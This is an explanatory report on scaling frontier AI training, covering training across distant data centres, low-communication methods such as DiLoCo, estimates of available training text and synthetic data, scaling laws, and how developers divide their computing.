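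Meta has run jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs spread across several buildings since Llama 4. Li and colleagues report that 11% of the traffic crosses between buildings, and that the slowest 1% of messages take 85 microseconds or more on those routes, compared with 40 inside a building. Meta's next machines may join regions more than 200 km apart. Its evidence for such distances comes from simulations and a test network with coils of fibre up to 500 km long. In these tests, rearranging the work made training up to 65% faster than with Meta's current set-up, so a developer joining distant sites needs to change the software as well as lengthen the cables.

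Nvidia ran the best published test over a real long-distance link. In 2025 it trained Nemotron-4, a dense model with 340 billion parameters, first on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago and then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The two-site run kept more than 96% of the single-site speed, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%. Nvidia limited the slowdown by splitting the data exchanged between the sites into chunks and sending them while the GPUs were still computing.

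The test does much to settle one dispute between analysts. Kan and colleagues thought 100 km was too far for Meta's sites to wait for one another. Patel and colleagues thought in 2024 that the 43-millisecond round trip between the American coasts would be hard to overcome in ordinary synchronous training. Nvidia's sites synchronised at every step with a round trip of 21 milliseconds. Li and colleagues also say that Meta considers only methods that don't alter the training result, because anything else would complicate work for the people who tune and debug the model. This is hard to reconcile with Kan and colleagues' view that Meta's sites are too far apart to wait for one another.

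Nvidia's run used 3,072 GPUs, only about 3% of the number in a frontier machine. For a given model and batch, adding GPUs shortens each step but doesn't reduce the amount of data the sites must exchange, so a larger machine has less time to overlap the exchange with computation. Nvidia published the run's speed but not its length, the number of tokens or the quality of the model.

The test is also a useful check on Epoch AI's ring. A 21-millisecond round trip corresponds to about 2,100 km of fibre each way, twice the distance between the sites, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. If the ring were also twice as long as planned, the exchange would take 5% of a step instead of 4.5%. That would matter less than the fibre bill, which would also double.

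Microsoft has made two claims about its link between Wisconsin and Atlanta, but has not supported either with a reported training run. It says its dedicated fibre, which increased the company's total fibre mileage by more than a quarter in a year, will let distant sites finish in weeks a job that would otherwise take months. It also says the sites should be able to train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters.

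The distance does not make the plan implausible, though. For a model of 10 trillion parameters, Nesov's estimate for the largest model of 2026, the two sites would exchange 160 terabits per step. The exchange would take 0.16 seconds at 1 petabit per second, a bandwidth that Patel and colleagues thought reasonable between regions.

Equipment makers are preparing for customers who want to do the same. In August 2025 Nvidia announced Spectrum-XGS, a version of its Ethernet for joining data centres, according to insideHPC's *The AI Superfactory* (2025). Nvidia points out that older long-distance Ethernet only had to make sure the data arrived. In a synchronous run the data also have to arrive on time. The new product shows that Nvidia expects demand, but it isn't evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model this way.

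### Exchanging less often

Over an ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second, one gradient of the 72-trillion-parameter model would take 32 hours to arrive. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, designed DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) for slow links. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps, H, with an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW and no contact with the others.
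3. The sites compare their parameters with the starting values and average the changes.
4. A second, "outer" optimiser treats the average change as if it were a gradient and updates the shared parameters. The next round starts from these.

Suppose a parameter starts at 10 and two sites move it to 9.6 and 9.8. Simple averaging would set it to 9.7, a change of −0.3. DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses momentum, which adds part of the changes from earlier rounds. If those changes also lowered the parameter, the new value might be 9.6. The Google researchers found that momentum gave much better models than simple averaging.

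Exchanging once every H steps divides the total traffic by H, but the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured the effect on a small language model using perplexity, a measure of prediction error. With two groups of chips, perplexity was 34.1 when they synchronised every step, 35.4 every 128 steps and 36.4 every 512. With four groups, it was 34.1, 33.3 and 36.0. The effect of waiting 128 steps is therefore within the noise, while waiting 512 steps raised perplexity both times.

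Google has since fixed two practical problems with DiLoCo. The original method sends the whole model at once, so it still needs a fast link for a short time. Streaming DiLoCo splits the model into fragments and sends them at different steps while training continues. With Decoupled DiLoCo, sites no longer have to wait for one another, because a central program collects each fragment from whichever sites are ready, updates it and sends it back.

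This makes uneven hardware much less of a problem. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a test with eight groups of chips from two generations, which ran at different speeds. The chips spent 84% of their time on useful work when the program waited for all eight groups, and 100% when it didn't wait for all of them. The program still needed a short grace period for slower groups. Without one, it often updated the model from a single group's work, and the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7.

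Adding more sites also shrinks the combined update, because the changes from different sites are nearly at right angles and partly cancel when averaged. The average of M changes of length R has a length of only about R/√M, which is a quarter of R for 16 sites. To keep the update at full size, Google averages the lengths and directions separately. With 16 groups, this raised the average image score of a 2-billion-parameter model from 28.2 to 33.6, but ordinary training reached 38.2. Google expects larger models and longer training to close the gap. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) examines whether techniques for merging separately trained models could help, though Google tried several and found its own averaging better.

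With eight groups, the results are much closer.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Text score, ordinary / Decoupled DiLoCo | Image score, ordinary / Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 / 64.9 | 50.6 / 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 / 62.8 | 49.3 / 47.2 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 / 69.8 | 58.7 / 58.8 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 55.3 |

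DiLoCo does better than ordinary training in some comparisons and worse in others, and longer training seems to favour it. But the paper mentions a 2025 experiment by Acker and colleagues in which a version of DiLoCo produced worse models than ordinary training. The largest run in the table used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, some 43,000 times less than Nesov's estimate for a frontier model.

Google also tried the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model in four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training, but calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody would attempt conventional training over such slow links. The more telling result is that the scattered groups ran at about the same speed as groups in a single data centre.

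Larger models have been trained similarly. Google's paper cites Covenant-72B, a 2026 project that pretrained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, with participants who didn't have to trust one another. That model is less than a hundredth of the size Nesov estimates for the largest models.

Douillard puts the bandwidth needed to train a simulated 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres at 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198. A factor of four comes from compressing each number from 16 bits to 4, which hardly affected quality in a small test, though compressing to two bits ruined the model. The rest comes from exchanging data less often and letting each exchange take longer.

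The same approach would cut the bandwidth that a link in Epoch AI's ring needs from 6 petabits per second to about 10 terabits per second, a fifth of what a single fibre pair carries. Google's experiments used 24 fragments and sent one per step. A twenty-fourth of the 72-trillion-parameter gradient is 48 terabits, and the link would have the full 4.8-second step to carry it. Nobody has tried anything close to this, so it is not known whether a model of this size would train well with 23 groups.

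### What distance still costs

If accidents cut each 1,000 km of fibre twice a year, Epoch AI's ring would have two or three cuts during a 100-day run. The run could continue after one cut if the software rearranged the exchange along the remaining line, but a second cut before the repair would split the machine in two. With DiLoCo, a site that loses its connection can keep training for a while. If it stays disconnected too long, it needs a fresh copy of the model and of the optimiser's averages. By Google's formula, sending this copy without delaying the other sites takes three times the normal bandwidth on top of the usual traffic. On Epoch AI's ring, the total would be about 40 terabits per second, which one fibre pair can still carry.

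A synchronous run can easily use sites of different sizes if their speeds are steady. In Patel and colleagues' example of two campuses with 100,000 and 75,000 GPUs, the smaller one processes three quarters as many tokens per step, and the average weights each campus by its share of the tokens. Epoch AI adds that the developer can change these shares when a site has to use less power during peak demand. Sudden changes in speed are harder to handle, because the other sites wait until the software detects the change and rebalances the work.

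The developer also has to keep all the sites free for one job at the same time. If one opens three months late, the others must start without it or do other work. DiLoCo makes it easier to add a site partway through. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, doubling the number of groups for part of the run cut training time by 25%. Ordinary data parallelism saved no time, because it had to pause training to copy the model to each new group.

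Permits may well be the hardest part of connecting distant sites. Patel and colleagues say that most of the cost of a long fibre route is permits and digging, so laying 1,000 pairs costs only slightly more than laying 200. But a developer that needs 120 new pairs through several states has to wait for the permits and the digging, while one that needs a single pair might be able to rent it on an existing cable. Avoiding that wait could be DiLoCo's main attraction for a company in a hurry, because saving months of construction matters far more than saving milliseconds per step.

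### A result that would settle it

Synchronous data parallelism performs the same calculation wherever the replicas are, apart from rounding, so a developer has to show only that it is fast and reliable enough over long distances. A convincing result would be a complete pretraining run of at least 10²⁷ FLOP across sites several hundred kilometres apart, with no more than about half the GPUs at any one site. The developer would have to publish the utilisation and the time lost to failures, and both would have to be within about 5% of its single-campus figures. No developer appears to have published such a run.

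DiLoCo changes the training computation, so its supporters would also have to prove the quality of the resulting model. Nobody will pay to train a frontier model twice just to compare methods. But a developer could take a checkpoint from late in a run, continue one copy with DiLoCo and another with ordinary training on a single campus, and compare their losses after the same number of tokens. It could also train pairs of smaller models from scratch, each pair ten times larger than the last. If DiLoCo's disadvantage stayed near zero as the models grew, a frontier developer would have good reason to use it for a full run.

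## Training data and the return on a larger run

A larger model needs more training text, and the amount is the same whether the run uses one site or twenty. If developers run short of text, or if larger runs stop producing much better models, they have little reason to build a bigger machine.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times the computing make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

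In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computing. The OpenAI researchers had set up every run for the same amount of text, so runs on less text gave worse results than they could have. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It took about as much computing as Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a large set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

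Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became the usual rule. It rests on only two large runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that very large models should be somewhat smaller than it implies.

Developers often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI lists 26 for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and 96 for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, and some recent open models were trained on up to 480 per active parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this deliberate overtraining, which produces a small model that takes little compute to run.

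Serving a large model can take more computing than training it. With Nesov's estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, a developer could train a model with 3.3 trillion active parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, or one with 0.66 trillion on 500 tokens per parameter. Serving takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. After 1,000 trillion tokens, serving the larger model would have taken five times as much computing as training it, and serving the smaller one about as much as training it. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites Google's own figure of 3,200 trillion tokens handled a month in May 2026.

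| Run | FLOP | Tokens, at 20 per parameter | Tokens, at 500 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's estimate for 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 66 trillion | 330 trillion |
| 1 GW site, 100 days | 5 × 10²⁷ | 130 trillion | 640 trillion |
| First stage in Ohio, three months | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 290 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| Epoch AI's 10 GW example | 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion | 2,000 trillion |

The figures in the last column are only five times those in the column before it, although the ratio is 25 times higher, because the models are five times smaller.

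### How much text there is

Storing this much text is easy. A token is about 4 bytes of plain text, so 2,000 trillion tokens take up 8 petabytes, which would fit on 80 solid-state drives of 100 TB each. Over a 100-day run, the whole 10 GW system would read 230 million tokens per second, or less than 1 GB per second. That is under a tenth of what one fast drive can deliver.

Finding the text is much harder. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates how much there is. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text on a typical page, which is about 440 trillion tokens at 4 bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a middle estimate of 510 trillion and a plausible range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

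Only some of this text is worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from experiments with filtered web text that a developer can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model noticeably worse. Training on the same text several times partly makes up for the loss, and they estimated that it is equivalent to having three to five times as much text. If a developer keeps a fifth of the text and repetition is worth a factor of four, 510 trillion tokens become the equivalent of about 400 trillion. In their 2024 revision, they estimated the effective supply at around 300 trillion tokens, with a likely range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Epoch AI, where most of them worked, doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate for text.

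Epoch AI's 10 GW example would therefore need nearly seven times the central estimate and twice the top of the range. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about what the first stage of the Ohio site could do in three months. At 500 tokens per parameter, they are enough for only 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly less than Nesov's estimate for models that already exist. If both estimates are about right, the developers of those models either used fewer tokens per parameter or trained on a good deal besides public text, but they haven't said which. The training sets listed in *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) are for much smaller models, such as DeepSeek V3 (14.8 trillion tokens) and Qwen 2.5 (up to 18 trillion).

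Private text could add to the supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging services each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, but they expect that using this text would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Much of it is low quality, it belongs to competing companies, and training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy. Paying people to write more is impractical. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

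### Reading the same text again

Repetition helps less each time, because the model has already learned most of what it can from a passage and begins to memorise the wording. A 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated training could raise the effective size of a data set by at most 3 to 15 times. Villalobos and colleagues use this range but lower the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would waste a great deal of computing. Developers typically train on their data one to four times.

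*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) compared repeating text with adding written-out reasoning to it. Two models with 8 billion parameters each trained for 40 billion tokens, with only 10 billion tokens of original text available. One went through the text four times, and its scores levelled off or rose slowly after the first pass. The other went through the text once, with reasoning that a language model had added to each document, and it kept improving, especially in mathematics. Part of this gain may be knowledge from the model that wrote the reasoning, which had presumably trained on far more than 10 billion tokens. The experiment was also far smaller than a frontier training run.

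Changing the model's task could make repetition more useful. A diffusion language model learns to restore text after some of its tokens are hidden or altered, so the exercise differs each time the model sees a passage. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites two groups that independently found these models much less prone to memorising repeated text than ordinary ones. If this holds at large scale, the factor of five is too low, though a developer would have to train a different kind of model.

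### Text written by models

Models can also generate training text. They could produce enough of it, since Google's systems handle 2,000 trillion tokens in less than three weeks, but it is unclear whether a new model would learn anything from it.

Epoch AI suggests how it might. A model that reasons step by step can write better text than it would write directly, and Epoch AI treats this as equal to the quality of a model trained with ten times as much computing. The reasoning also makes each finished token about ten times as expensive. Suppose that a model with 1 trillion parameters writes text for a successor trained with ten times the computing, which would have about 3.2 trillion parameters. Then

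- writing one token takes 2 × 10¹² × 10 = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP,
- training on it takes 6 × 3.2 × 10¹² = 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP.

Replacing all the natural text would therefore roughly double the computing needed, though not the size of the synchronised machine. But in 2024 Epoch AI knew of nobody who had successfully used this method to pretrain a frontier model.

The main danger of synthetic data is that errors accumulate when each model trains on the previous model's output. Rare facts and unusual phrasings gradually disappear, and the text becomes more uniform and less realistic, a process researchers call model collapse. Mixing in human text and discarding bad output both reduce the problem. In programming and mathematics, a computer can test answers, so a developer can generate many attempts and keep the correct ones. Judging an essay is harder, and if the judge makes mistakes, more computing eventually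 stops improving the text. Synthetic data is therefore a reliable substitute for human text only in some subjects, including those developers currently care about most.

### Images and video

Epoch AI estimates that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It assumes that a very efficient model could represent each image, or each second of video, with 22 tokens, which gives roughly 400 trillion tokens. Audio adds another 50 to 100 trillion.

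These totals depend heavily on how a model encodes pictures. One model that Epoch AI describes uses 1,024 tokens per image. At that rate the same images and video would come to 20,000 trillion tokens but contain no more information. It is also unclear how much a model learns about language from pictures. Some experiments show a benefit from training on text and another medium together, but research on this is limited.

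Epoch AI expects between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030, counting every medium. The top of that range requires a high estimate for every factor, including ten passes through the data. At 20 tokens per parameter, 400 trillion tokens would still be enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly twice what the first stage of the Ohio site could do in three months. At 500 tokens per parameter, the same data would be enough for only about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

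### Learning from attempts

Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to score the answers, instead of finished text. If a developer has a million problems and the model tries each one 100 times, writing 20,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 2 trillion tokens. For a model with 1 trillion active parameters, writing them takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.3% of Nesov's estimate for a whole frontier run. To use as much computing as pretraining, the developer would need hundreds of times as many problems, much longer attempts or many more passes through the same problems. Good problems with reliable scoring could therefore become the scarce resource.

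Each attempt also gives the model little information. In reinforcement learning, 20,000 tokens of work may produce a single score, right or wrong, whereas in pretraining the computer compares every predicted token with a real one. But reinforcement learning can teach the model things that no text contains. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned Go entirely from games against itself. According to Epoch AI, DeepMind used about 100 times as much computing to play the games as to train the model on them.

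The work divides similarly for language models if the developer trains only on the best attempts. If four out of every hundred are kept, generating the attempts takes almost 90% of the arithmetic. Only the training, which is the remaining tenth or so, needs the synchronised machine.

### What ten times the computing buys

Loss, or average prediction error, falls in a regular way as models and data sets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

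loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for a limited model and the third the penalty for limited data. Their fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

| Run, at 20 tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Part above E |
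|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.3 trillion | 66 trillion | 1.768 | 0.078 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 10 trillion | 210 trillion | 1.745 | 0.055 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 33 trillion | 660 trillion | 1.729 | 0.039 |

Each tenfold increase in computing removes a little under 30% of the avoidable loss, so halving that loss takes about a hundred times as much computing. The exact values are doubtful, because the largest model in the fit was 200 times smaller than the one in the first row, but Toby Ord's objection relies on this pattern.

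The strongest reply is that a small drop in loss can matter a lot in long tasks. Suppose an AI agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and one mistake ruins the task. It would finish a 500-step task 0.7% of the time. A better model that makes 30% fewer mistakes would finish 3% of the time, more than four times as often. For a 10-step task, the success rate would rise only from 90% to 93%. The example assumes that mistakes fall in proportion to avoidable loss, which nobody has established for real tasks.

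The return on a larger run also depends on its cost. Over 100 days, the servers and network of a 1 GW site lose roughly $1 billion of their value, so a run ten times larger would cost around $10 billion, plus electricity and buildings. The better model has to earn the extra $9 billion quickly, because the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

### Where the computing goes

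Training runs stopped growing for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5 six months earlier, although GPT-5 was the better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons to see this as a pause. First, OpenAI was short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI said it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and thought a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Second, researchers had found cheaper ways to improve a model than more pretraining. GPT-6 Astra's run, on 100,000 newer GPUs, may well have exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP, which supports the idea of a pause.

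A larger run doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. Finding such improvements takes many experiments, and You says companies use a lot of their total computing on these. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers want to be sure their method is right before committing to a long run.

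Public evidence from 2026 on exactly how computing is divided among pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving is poor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's research in the autumn. A planned part of the assessment would have checked how Anthropic splits its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR had reached any conclusions, according to Globaia. Even that check would not have separated pretraining from the other uses.

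Epoch AI's *Data Insights* provides one indirect sign. It reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing can therefore serve more agents than before, but the figures don't show how many chips developers assign to them. Another sign is that OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay, so some research computing is itself used for serving.

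### Who uses the largest sites

A site's capacity is also a poor guide to the size of a run because several companies may share the site. In June, Epoch AI listed the users of each large site.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
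| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | Anthropic, G42 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta |

Some of these entries are informed guesses. Epoch AI calls both users of Fairwater Atlanta "likely", and it doesn't publish how companies divide a site. If Anthropic used a third of Colossus 2, the rest would be slightly under a million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI would have more than that at Abilene. The world's largest data centre may therefore not contain the largest machine that one developer can use.

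A developer's total computing capacity can also be much larger than that of any one of its sites. In early June, Anthropic was the only listed user of New Carlisle, Colossus 1 and two smaller Amazon sites, which together had about 1.35 million H100-equivalents, half of them at New Carlisle. Anthropic could train at one site and use the others for experiments, reinforcement learning or serving customers, without having to link the sites.

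### Has progress slowed?

The record for 2026 doesn't show the smaller gains we would expect if Ord's objection already described AI progress as a whole. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a rise of about 10 points a year. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026, a rise of 16 points in thirteen months.

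The index alone can't settle the question, because its scale depends on statistical assumptions, and ten points at the top may not represent the same gain in ability as ten points at the bottom. Some evidence from outside the tests supports the same conclusion. Mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 4% of new mathematics preprints in April 2026 and in 25% in August. In 6% of the August preprints, they credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the rise must come from habit and fashion, but substantial contributions are hard to explain without better models.

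This record is evidence against a general slowdown, but it doesn't prove that larger runs are worthwhile. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by only two points on the index and trails it by three in software engineering. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the progress since 2025 came from larger runs and how much from reinforcement learning or better methods. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result about 2.5-fold each year, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.

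Ord's argument may soon face a harder test, because the computing used in the largest training runs is likely to grow more slowly. It has grown fivefold a year, partly because the runs have become longer. Epoch AI expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense. Without longer runs, growth would be about 3.6-fold a year. Even that would be hard to sustain. The total computing power of AI chips sold has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the largest run would need a bigger share of the chips every year.

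At fivefold annual growth, developers can halve the avoidable loss in a little under three years. At 2.5-fold growth, it would take five years, or about two and a half years if methods also kept improving 2.5-fold a year. Progress could therefore continue at roughly its recent pace, but it would depend as much on research as on the size of the machine.
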